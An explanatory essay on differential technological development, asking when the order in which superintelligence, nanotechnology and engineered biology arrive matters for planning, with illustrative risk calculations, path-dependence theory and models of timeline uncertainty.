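# When the order of transformative technologies matters for planning despite uncertain timelines

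## What does it mean to say that the order of technologies matters?

Writers on the long-term future often name four technologies that are not yet mature but could each change civilisation: superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), whole brain emulation (software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would), molecular nanotechnology (machines that assemble objects atom by atom) and engineered biology, including viruses designed to spread or kill. Nobody knows when any of them will arrive, but people still argue about which should come first, because one could make the next safer or more dangerous. "Order of arrival" means which of two or more technologies first becomes usable at a scale that matters. A vaccine that works in one laboratory but that no factory can yet produce has not arrived in this sense.

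### Differential technological development

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. This means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous, so that protection arrives before the danger.

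Bostrom came to this idea because he doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach could mean the end of humanity if the technology is a self-replicating machine that can survive in the open. People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and possibly the order in which they arrive.

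Bostrom's main example is nanotechnology. Suppose a laboratory builds a general assembler, a device that can make a wide range of structures to atomic precision from a design, feedstock and energy. People could use it to make replicators that destroy the biosphere, or to build a defence against them. Bostrom wanted the defence in place before the offence reaches many independent powers, because once many parties have a technology it is extremely hard to stop it spreading. He worried most about the case where the replicator is much easier to build than the defence, so that the offence comes first by default. In biology, the same reasoning favours vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics over anything that helps to make or deliver a weapon.

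Bostrom also put superintelligence on the list of technologies to hurry along, which may surprise a reader today. He granted that it has dangers of its own, but held that people will have to face them at some point whatever they do. Superintelligence could shorten the vulnerable period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. So superintelligence should come first, unless it is important to reach it by way of brain emulation, which nanotechnology would make much easier. (He ranked the technologies again in a 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.)

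This argument fails if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, because its early arrival would then make the nanotechnology problem worse, as Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Nielsen suspects that few people now would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders how far the label just reflects people's current worries. Other technologies are also hard to classify. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worthwhile even if it won't stop the most determined people.

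The concept can still be useful despite these problems. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials reduce risk. But choosing a preferred order depends on correctly judging which technology is protective, and that judgement seems unreliable for technologies that may be decades away.

A blunter objection is that the effort is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. Bostrom answers in *Superintelligence* that even if every such technology arrives eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. *Differential technological development*, a short introduction to the idea, quotes his answer at length.

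Order also matters for protective measures that are not technologies. A treaty, like a vaccine, can come too late. Bostrom's term "differential technological development" covers inventions in the ordinary sense but not philosophical insights or political institutions. Other writers therefore widened it to "differential intellectual progress", which means putting risk-reducing ideas ahead of risk-increasing ones. Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed "differential progress" for risk-reducing developments of any sort.

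### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

Whether dangerous technologies should come as late as possible depends on the kind of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, which is a reason to leave that condition quickly. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates this with asteroids. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. If a catastrophe had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance would be about 4.9 per cent over fifty years and about 9.5 per cent over a century.

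A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, is the one-off risk of going through a technology's arrival. AI is perhaps the clearest example. The danger begins when the transition does, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no presumption for or against delay. The case for delay depends on whether people would use the extra time to make the transition safer.

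Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares choosing when to develop superintelligence to choosing when to operate on a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small but cumulative daily risk of death. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but gives the patient years of better health if it succeeds. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient could die before then.

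The trade-off fits in one line. Let h be the yearly state risk, and p(t) the chance that the transition fails if it happens at time t. If a successful transition ends the state risk, the chance of coming through both is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a safe transition, 1 − p(t), grows each year by a larger proportion than h, the annual state risk. The best time for the transition is when the two rates are equal, a result Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder. With a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year and an 80 per cent chance of a safe transition, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance above roughly 80.4 per cent.

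The size of h depends on what one counts. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive now, for whom ageing and disease are a state risk that kills 170,000 people a day. If the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would leave deaths from ageing and disease out of h, since they don't threaten the species, and would wait much longer for a small gain in safety. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself.

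A single sequence can contain both kinds of risk. If dangerous nanotechnology arrives before defences against it, the world is vulnerable until those defences arrive, and the longer the gap, the more risk accumulates. If most of the danger from superintelligence comes at its arrival, the length of the gap matters less than the preparations people have made by then.

### Ordering, gradualness and distance from now

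Someone might prefer a technology to arrive in fifty years rather than five for any of three reasons, each of which calls for different work.

Sometimes the order matters because a particular safeguard should exist first. Benchtop DNA printers, for example, let a laboratory make genetic material in-house. It would be good to have reliable screening for dangerous sequences before these printers become cheap. The calendar date doesn't matter in itself. Cheap printers would be fine in five years if screening took four, but not in fifty years if screening took sixty. The useful work is to speed up screening, forecast which will come first, and arrange to delay the printers if screening falls behind.

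How gradually a technology develops is a separate question from the order in which technologies arrive. A gene drive, for example, is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would carry it. A cautious regulator might want developers to release gene drives in small steps, so that people can watch how one behaves before they try the next. Small steps provide early warnings and give safety researchers a fair idea of what the mature technology will look like. Making sudden jumps visible to outsiders and persuading developers to slow down after a breakthrough help keep development gradual, whichever other technologies exist by then.

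The remaining reason is distance from now. A technology that arrives later leaves more time for whatever protective work is already under way, including the slow growth of laws and norms. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The proposal would also force AI laboratories to be more transparent, which serves gradualness, so it isn't a pure example of this reason. Such a delay is less targeted than getting one safeguard in first, but it is more robust because it doesn't depend on having picked the right safeguard.

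A general slowdown can serve one of these reasons without serving the others. Suppose slower research delays every technology by ten years, so that cheap DNA printers move from 2030 to 2040 and screening from 2032 to 2042. Legislatures gain a decade, but the order is unchanged and there are still two years of printers without screening. A slowdown can also make progress less gradual. If AI software stalls while computing hardware keeps improving, the eventual breakthrough will have far more computing power available and could be more abrupt than it would have been earlier.

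### Path dependence

People who think that order matters often call technological change "path-dependent". In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page complained that the phrase had become a trendy way to say that history matters, and he tried to define it precisely.

Write h_t for everything that has happened up to time t, in order, and {h_t} for the same events with the order thrown away. In a path-dependent process the next outcome is

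x_(t+1) = G_t(h_t),

where G_t is the rule, possibly a random one, that turns the past into the next outcome. Swapping two past events can change the result. If instead

x_(t+1) = G_t({h_t}),

then it matters which events happened and how often, but their sequence makes no difference. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path". Think of jurors who announce their opinions one after another. A juror who is swayed only by the number of guilty votes so far is in a phat-dependent process. If it also matters to the juror who spoke first, the process is path-dependent.

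A process can depend on its history without depending on the order of past events. The Pólya urn, social scientists' favourite illustration of path dependence, works this way and so fails Page's test. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Early draws have lasting effects, and the share of maroon balls may settle at 80 per cent, 63 per cent or any other value. But once the urn has gained three maroon balls and one brown, the order in which they came does not affect the probabilities of later draws.

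The order in which two technologies arrive might make no difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster and nanotechnology a 10 per cent chance, and that neither figure depends on whether the other technology already exists. Leaving aside what happens between their arrivals, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, in either order. A claim that order matters therefore has to explain why one technology's risk changes when the other has come first, or why the time between them is dangerous.

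Page also distinguishes single outcomes from the long run. Whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold-seekers led the American expansion westward affected which regions filled up first. But people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. The Ergodic Theorem suggests that this sort of convergence is normal for a large class of processes. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, then its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same whatever happened early on.

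So anyone who says that the order of technologies matters permanently needs to explain which condition fails. For existential risks, a decent answer is that extinction is irreversible. If there is also a state of lasting safety that the world would never leave, then the process has two possible endings, and early events can change how likely each one is.

Policy writers use "path dependence" more loosely. *Preparing for Launch*, a 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes AI progress as especially path-dependent because the most powerful models are general-purpose, many offensive capabilities also have a defensive side, and progress is sensitive to initial conditions such as the supply of training data. Only the point about offence and defence is about order. AI that can break into computer systems can also find and patch their weaknesses, and much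 may depend on which use matures first. Page explicitly distinguishes sensitivity to initial conditions from path dependence, and in the essay it is a better argument that people could change the order than that the order matters.

*When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) traces path dependence in political institutions to behavioural spillovers, in which people bring habits from existing institutions into a new one. The same institution can therefore perform differently depending on what came before it.

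### Outcomes and plans

Saying that the order of technologies matters can mean that the order changes the outcome, or that knowing the order, or being able to influence it, changes the best plan. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first does not imply the second.

A hypothetical small country expects two technologies from abroad: a cheap tool for designing pathogens and a method for producing new vaccines within weeks. It cannot speed up or delay either one. If the vaccine method comes first, an engineered outbreak would kill 1,000 of its people. If the design tool comes first, the outbreak would kill 100,000. The health ministry can afford either a stockpile of masks, which would halve the deaths in both cases, or extra hospital beds, which would cut them by a tenth. The order makes a hundredfold difference to how many people die, but even a perfect forecast of it would not change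 what the ministry should buy, because masks save more lives in both cases.

How often such cases occur is an empirical question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* discusses when advanced AI will arrive, not the order of technologies, but it shows the same pattern. Outreach to school and college students seems much less valuable if advanced AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045, while many other strategies are worth pursuing across a range of dates.

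Small changes to the example would make the order matter to the ministry. If hospital beds were the better purchase whenever vaccines come first, a forecast of the order would be worth paying for. And if the ministry could speed up the vaccine method, the hundredfold difference would give it a stronger reason to spend money on that than on anything else in its budget, even without a forecast.

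## When does a different order lead to a different outcome?

If the risk from each technology is the same whatever came before it, the order doesn't affect the chance of surviving them all. With illustrative risks of 10 per cent for superintelligence and 20 per cent for nanotechnology, the total risk is 28 per cent whichever comes first.

The order could still affect when a disaster happens. If the two technologies arrive twenty years apart, having the less risky one first makes people more likely to survive those twenty years. They would care about that, but the order does not affect whether civilisation survives in the end.

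Two risks can also be correlated without the order mattering. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 10 per cent risk from each technology, or careless, with a 50 per cent risk from each. Each technology initially looks 30 per cent risky. If the world survives one of them, it is more likely to be careful, and the risk from the other drops to about 24 per cent. Yet the chance of surviving both is 53 per cent in either order, because surviving the first is evidence that the world is careful but doesn't make it any safer. So a forecaster who gives nanotechnology a lower risk "if superintelligence has already gone well" doesn't necessarily have a reason to prefer superintelligence first.

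### When one technology changes the risk of another

Now suppose that superintelligence would help people to handle nanotechnology, and would cut the risk from nanotechnology from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Superintelligence still carries a 10 per cent risk whether it comes first or second. If it comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent, which is more than twice as high.

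More generally, let a_1 and a_2 be the risk from superintelligence when it comes first and second, and n_1 and n_2 the same for nanotechnology. Superintelligence first is the safer order when

(1 − a_1)(1 − n_2) > (1 − n_1)(1 − a_2).

The order of two technologies matters only if one reduces the other's risk by more than the other reduces its own. Suppose each carries a 20 per cent risk if it comes first and a 10 per cent risk if it comes second. The total risk is then 28 per cent in either order, because each makes the other safer by the same amount.

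If people have to rush superintelligence to get it first, a_1 will be higher than a_2. According to the formula, with the other figures unchanged, getting superintelligence first stops being an advantage once a_1 reaches about 26.5 per cent.

### Risk during the gap

The calculation so far leaves out the time between the two arrivals. A world that has nanotechnology but no superintelligence to help control it might be vulnerable throughout this gap. If the state risk is 1 per cent a year and the gap is ten years, the total risk with nanotechnology first rises from 28 to 34.9 per cent. A world with superintelligence but no nanotechnology has state risks too, so the gap affects the ranking only if the risk accumulated during it differs between the two orders. If the state risks were equally high for equally long, each order's chance of survival would fall by the same proportion.

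Planners can easily count the same danger twice here. Bostrom's original worry about nanotechnology was the vulnerable period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences, which is a state risk. The 20 per cent may simply be that risk accumulated over ten years, at about 2.2 per cent a year. In that case, if superintelligence arrived only one year after nanotechnology and ended the danger, the total risk would be about 12.0 per cent, almost the same as if superintelligence came first.

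| Assumptions | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risks of 10% (superintelligence) and 20% (nanotechnology) | 28% | 28% |
| Superintelligence cuts nanotechnology's risk to 2% | 11.8% | 28% |
| The same, plus 1% a year for ten years while nanotechnology exists alone | 11.8% | 34.9% |
| Nanotechnology's danger is all state risk, at 2.2% a year, and the gap is one year | 11.8% | 12.0% |

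So two people could agree that nanotechnology is dangerous and that superintelligence would fix it, and still disagree about whether the order matters much.

### Protection before the threat

The simplest way one technology can change another's risk is by defending against it. A method for making vaccines quickly carries little danger of its own whenever it arrives, so the order matters almost entirely because a new pathogen is less dangerous if the method already exists.

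Late protection is often good enough, though. Order matters most when the harm is fast, hard to undo and something many people could cause. Bostrom argued in 2002 that a technology is extremely hard to contain once many parties share it, but Nielsen points to an exception. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto computer chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions continued in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade. If a dangerous technology depended on a supplier like that, a defence could arrive several years after the technology and still be in time, but a virus that copies itself doesn't depend on such a supplier.

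### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again wanted superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He expected it to remove almost all the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, either through countermeasures or by settling space so that no single disaster could kill everyone. He considered those risks fairly small. He thought the more important benefit was that superintelligence would make accidents with new technologies less likely, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and be better at noticing when a technology needs precautions. As in 2002, he expected the other technologies to do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. So if superintelligence comes first, people face its dangers without help but can use it to reduce the others, whereas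 if nanotechnology comes first, they face the dangers of both without help.

The earlier example, where total risk is 11.8 per cent with superintelligence first and 28 per cent with nanotechnology first, depends on superintelligence helping defenders more than attackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, along with the danger that whoever controls superintelligence takes over. IFP also warns that AI will not by default neutralise the risks it creates. If superintelligence instead raised nanotechnology's risk from 20 to 30 per cent, superintelligence first would carry a total risk of 37 per cent and would be the worse order.

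*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) avoids this problem by defining an "aligned" superintelligence as one that poses no danger itself and is powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. Total risk therefore stops rising once it exists. That seems a lot to put into a definition. A superintelligence that faithfully obeys its owner would build weapons if asked, and the owner might have rivals with superintelligences of their own.

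McAleese also tried to estimate how much risk delay adds and removes, taking many of the figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Each further year of alignment research, which aims to give AI safe and beneficial goals, might reduce that by about one percentage point. The state risks are much smaller. Ord put the existential risk from all natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. Together with natural pandemics, these add up to around 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk that a year of alignment research might remove. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks superintelligence could be delayed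 for a thousand years without much state risk building up.

Other new technologies are a bigger problem. Ord's estimates for this century were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. McAleese combined them to get about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI, and concluded that the case for speeding up superintelligence depends mostly on these risks. If they are larger than AI risk or growing, it might be right to speed up superintelligence.

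A year of delay should be compared with one year's share of the other dangers, not the century's total. Spread evenly, 8 per cent over a hundred years is about 0.08 per cent a year, a twelfth of what McAleese thinks a year of alignment research gains. On his figures, delay is therefore better here too, unless the other dangers are concentrated in the next few years or research becomes less productive. McAleese does expect diminishing returns to make further delay a net loss at some point, so he wouldn't extend the thousand-year delay to this case.

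This conclusion is only as reliable as the one-point figure, which is McAleese's own guess. He argues that it only has to be right to within a factor of ten. That is true for the comparison with state risk, since even a tenth of a point a year would be about 30 times larger than 0.003 per cent, but not for the comparison with other new technologies, where 0.1 would be practically equal to 0.08.

McAleese calls the plan of getting superintelligence first the "reordering strategy", and his main objection is that it leaves less time for alignment research. In the illustrative calculation, if each lost year adds a percentage point to superintelligence's risk, developing it five years earlier raises that risk from 10 to 15 per cent. The total risk is then 16.7 per cent, still well below the 28 per cent if nanotechnology comes first. Developing it twenty years earlier is worse than letting nanotechnology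 come first, with a total risk of 31.4 per cent. Slowing nanotechnology down would produce the same order without the lost time, and McAleese prefers this if it is feasible.

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing doesn't settle the matter because, as he explains in a note to readers, it leaves out the analysis from the perspective of someone who wants to minimise existential risk.

### Early choices that stick

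A technology can also shape later ones without causing any accident or attack. In a short post, *The First Future and the Best Future*, Katja Grace (2024) argues that AI developers should prioritize care over speed even if there were no chance of extinction. Today's systems shape the next ones, so the initial direction may affect the long-term path. She expects events to unfold quite differently if the first AI with roughly human abilities is a brain emulation than if it resembles GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. Grace thinks people who push for maximum speed are asking for the first future we can reach, when much better ones may still be possible.

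The post mostly states the view, with little explanation of why early designs would last. Brian Arthur (1989) proposed a mechanism for technologies in general in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two technologies compete for users, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn to improve it or because users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else.

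In the basic version, some people naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B. Before anyone has adopted either, a person's preferred technology is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. Each technology gains one point for every ten people who have adopted it. Suppose thirty people who prefer A arrive first, followed by thirty who prefer B. By then, A is worth 11 to the second group and B only 10, so they all choose A. If the groups arrive in the opposite order, everyone chooses B. If the two kinds of people alternate, neither technology gets far enough ahead to change anyone's choice, so each person adopts the one they naturally prefer. The same sixty people produce three different results depending on their order of arrival, so this is path dependence in Page's strict sense.

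Nobody in that version is making a mistake, since neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where A is worth 10 at first and gains one point for every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains three points for every ten. Each new adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

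The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that harmful lock-in of this sort requires very restrictive conditions. They complained that people confuse three claims. An early choice can have lasting effects that do no harm, like the choice between two equally good standards (first-degree path dependence). It can turn out badly although nobody could have known at the time (second-degree). Or people can end up with the worse technology even though somebody knew about the better one and could feasibly have got everyone to use it (third-degree). They count only this last, avoidable kind of mistake as a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often.

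Their reason is that people can profit from knowing that a technology is better. If the adopters in Arthur's example could see how the values change and expected enough others to join them, they would choose B from the start. Even if they couldn't, B's owner could sell it below cost to the first users and make the money back later. Video recorders are their main historical case. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time, which buyers wanted, and within months it was outselling Betamax despite Betamax's early lead.

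In a survey also called *Path Dependence*, Douglas Puffert reviews the dispute and answers that the interesting cases usually involve imperfect foresight. People may settle on a technology before anyone knows which is better. George Stephenson built early railways to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had used it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured a wider gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's. But foresight can also strengthen the tendency to lock-in. In Arthur's model, this can happen when people have rational expectations about what later users will choose, presumably because nobody wants to be left with the losing technology.

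The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis propose looks weak for AI or biotechnology, because the owner of a safer design can charge its own customers but not everyone else who benefits from a lower risk of extinction, least of all people not yet born. A mistake that nobody could have foreseen still changes the outcome, but planners can do less about it because they can't steer towards a better design without knowing which one it is. They might keep several designs in development until they know more, which fits Grace's case for care.

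Laws and institutions can also be hard to change once people have built their lives around them. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that has to reform a whole economy, as in Eastern Europe after communism. Nobody knows how well the reforms will work overall or how each person will fare, and the government can introduce them all at once or in stages. They found that staged reforms may be easier to start, and that the best sequence creates supporters for the later reforms. For example, if a hypothetical government allows private shops before it closes state factories, the new shopkeepers will want the reforms to continue, but if it closes the factories first, the unemployed workers will want the reforms to stop.

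Staging can also encourage investment, because businesses gain less by waiting to see how things turn out. A 1993 version of the paper adds that the extra investment may make the reforms harder to reverse. A later paper, *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, used evidence from former communist countries to simulate economic growth and found that even a relatively small chance of reversal is enough to make policymakers prefer staged reforms.

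Something similar could happen with technologies. If a government sets up safety inspections for an early technology, the inspectors and the firms that comply will have an interest in rules for the next one. If an industry grows rich before there are any rules, it will probably lobby against them. This is only an analogy, though. The government in these models chooses the order of reforms and can repeal one that fails, whereas no single body decides which transformative technology comes first, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released.

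### Can anyone tell which order is better?

Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree more than they realise about which technologies are protective, and people on each side tend to tell him that their answer is obvious. Like the missile shield and the vaccine from his list, several other technologies are hard to classify. A country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack is a means of devastating another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to control them. Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, could limit global warming. But Bostrom has warned against forms of it that a single person could use, and the aerosol expert Alan Robock thinks it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and so the food supply of a large population.

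Bostrom's 2002 list has two more examples, surveillance and superintelligence. Bostrom recommended surveillance to reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also called superintelligence protective, at a time when the public worried more about nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many would agree now, but he is coming to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate protection. If opinion about the most important technology on the list can change this much in two decades, nobody should be very confident in a preferred order.

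A preferred order can still be valuable when its effect is uncertain. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence would cut nanotechnology's risk from 20 to 2 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it would raise it to 40 per cent. The expected total risk is then about 22 per cent with superintelligence first, compared with 28 per cent with nanotechnology first. The advantage has shrunk from 16 percentage points to 6, and it disappears if the planner's confidence that superintelligence would cut the risk falls to about 53 per cent.

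Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had doubts about this way of reasoning. *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014) discusses how donors should help future generations, not the order of technologies, but his objection also applies here. He thought that people who took clear opportunities to do some good had a far better record, even in their effects on the distant future, than people who acted on highly uncertain arguments about it. His examples of what had helped most included the steam engine. He also valued tangible work because people learn from it as they go, while they can learn little from a plan for the distant future.

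The case for Bostrom's preferred order, superintelligence before nanotechnology, depends on five claims: nanotechnology is feasible, superintelligence can be controlled, it helps defenders more than attackers, rushing it doesn't make it much more dangerous, and somebody can change the order. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third. Being wrong about some of these would be harmless. If nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, trying to slow it down only wastes effort. But if superintelligence helps attackers more, speeding it up makes things worse.

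The comparison of track records is less convincing. Far more people have worked on practical inventions than have tried to influence the distant future, so we should expect most of the famous successes to be practical. Karnofsky accepted that people who are well placed to take on ambitious long shots should do so, and he softened further in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). Reading about the history of philanthropy had shown him many cases where somebody achieved a great deal mainly through reasoning and reflection. He thought this had happened often enough to make the approach worth imitating, even after allowing for forgotten failures. He now thought that a simple argument with no clear flaw deserves serious attention even if its conclusion is strange. He still thought that people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, gave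 too little weight to feedback.

One way to follow that advice is to work on smaller questions of order. People can check every year whether DNA screening will be ready before cheap DNA printers, and adjust their plans when they turn out to be wrong. Nobody will get to practise for the arrival of superintelligence. Nielsen similarly wants people from different backgrounds to reassess regularly whether a line of work is protective, and he wonders whether prediction markets would help. He would also like more historical studies of technologies that surprised everyone.

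Planners can also favour work that helps whatever order the technologies arrive in. McAleese includes AI safety research and international peace in this category. He excludes speeding up AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies, which he thinks could easily do net harm. In the illustrative calculation, research that halves the risk from superintelligence lowers the total risk from 11.8 to 6.9 per cent if superintelligence comes first, and from 28 to 24 per cent if nanotechnology does.

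## How much does uncertainty about dates weaken the case for acting on the order?

Trying to influence whether superintelligence or nanotechnology comes first can still make sense even though nobody can date either to within a few years. The order depends on the gap between the two arrivals, and someone can be fairly sure of that gap while being very unsure of both dates. For example, a parent may have no idea when two children will get back from a football match but know that they will arrive within a minute of each other because they are on the same bus.

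The calculation that follows is this reference's own and uses only standard probability.

### Why common shocks cancel

Call the arrival dates T_S for superintelligence and T_N for nanotechnology. The gap is

G = T_N − T_S,

which is positive if superintelligence comes first and negative if nanotechnology does.

Suppose a forecaster predicts when two technologies will arrive and gives each date a standard deviation of 15 years. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, each technology has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within 15 years of its central date. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the gap between the arrival dates has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or about 21 years, so it is even harder to predict than either date.

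The errors probably aren't independent, though. A recession could delay both technologies, and a jump in computing power could bring both forward. To include such a common shock, split each date into a central forecast (a or b), a shared part C, and a part E that affects only one technology:

T_S = a + C + E_S

T_N = b + C + E_N

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

G = (b − a) + E_N − E_S.

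The common shock C has cancelled. A recession that delays both technologies by five years changes both dates and leaves the order alone.

The standard deviation of the gap, s, comes from

s² = σ_S² + σ_N² − 2ρσ_Sσ_N,

where σ_S and σ_N are the standard deviations of the two dates and ρ is their correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely they move together. With 15 years for each date and a correlation of 0.98, s is only 3 years. Almost all the uncertainty about the dates is then shared, and only about two years' worth belongs to each technology separately.

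A correlation of 0.98 is extreme. The gap's standard deviation is 6.7 years at a correlation of 0.9, 9.5 years at 0.8, and 15 years at 0.5, the same as for each date. So the gap is easier to predict than the dates only if the correlation is above 0.5. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this correlation for two technologies that don't exist yet. Both depend on the same world economy and probably on the same computers, which suggests a high correlation. But they might also compete for money and scientists, so a boom in one would delay the other. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the gap's standard deviation to 26 years.

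A shock also has to move both dates by the same number of years to cancel completely. Nanotechnology needs a lot of slow laboratory work, so cheaper computing might speed it up less than it speeds up AI. If nanotechnology moves only half as far as superintelligence in response to C, half the shock stays in the gap, and the 3 years become about 8. Once one technology has arrived, a recession can delay only the other, which can lengthen the gap but can't change the order.

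### How much one year changes the odds

If the gap is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the chance that superintelligence comes first is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Now suppose somebody speeds up superintelligence by one year. This changes the order only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived less than a year after nanotechnology. The chance of that is about

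(1/s) × φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve.

When the odds are even (m = 0), moving one technology's expected date by a year changes the probability of the order by 1.9 percentage points if s is 21 years and by 13.3 points if s is 3 years. The forecaster is equally unsure of the dates in both cases, but the same one-year change has seven times the effect when most of the uncertainty is shared between the two dates.

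More uncertainty about the gap doesn't always weaken the case for acting. Suppose nanotechnology has an expected lead of ten years. If s is 3, nanotechnology is almost certain to come first, and shifting the gap by one year changes that probability by only 0.05 percentage points. If s is 10, superintelligence has a realistic chance of being close behind, and a one-year shift changes the probability by 2.4 points. If s is 40, the possible gaps are so spread out that few fall within a year of zero, and the effect drops to 1.0 point. For any given expected lead m, a one-year shift has the most effect when s equals the size of m.

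| Nanotechnology's expected lead | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that superintelligence comes first | Shift from speeding it up by a year | Resulting cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 21 years | 50% | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 0 years | 3 years | 50% | 13.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 years | 3 years | 0.04% | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |
| 10 years | 10 years | 16% | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
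| 10 years | 40 years | 40% | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

The last column is the shift multiplied by the stake, which is the difference in total risk between the two orders. In the earlier example, where superintelligence would make nanotechnology much safer, the stake was 16.2 percentage points (28 per cent minus 11.8 per cent).

The formula is for small changes, so it is only approximate when a year is large compared with s. In the third row, the exact effect of speeding up superintelligence by a year is still tiny, at 0.09 points. A firm lead reduces the effect of small accelerations more than that of large ones. Ten years of acceleration would raise the odds in that row from almost nothing to 50 per cent, but in the last row only from 40 to 50 per cent.

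These benefits have to be weighed against the alignment research lost by rushing. McAleese guessed that each lost year of this research adds about a percentage point to the risk from superintelligence, which in this example would add about 0.9 points to the total risk. With even odds, rushing superintelligence by a year is a mistake if s is 21 years, because it adds 0.9 points of risk and removes only 0.3. If s is 3 years, it removes 2.2 points and is worth doing. The break-even point is about 7 years. Two people who agree about every risk in the example and about both dates could still disagree about whether to rush, because they disagree about how closely the dates move together. Delaying nanotechnology by a year would shift the odds by the same amount without losing any alignment research.

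Doubt about which order is better shrinks the benefit further. The planner in the previous section who saw a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would make nanotechnology more dangerous had a stake of about 6 points instead of 16. With even odds and s at 21 years, a year of acceleration gains that planner about a tenth of a point.

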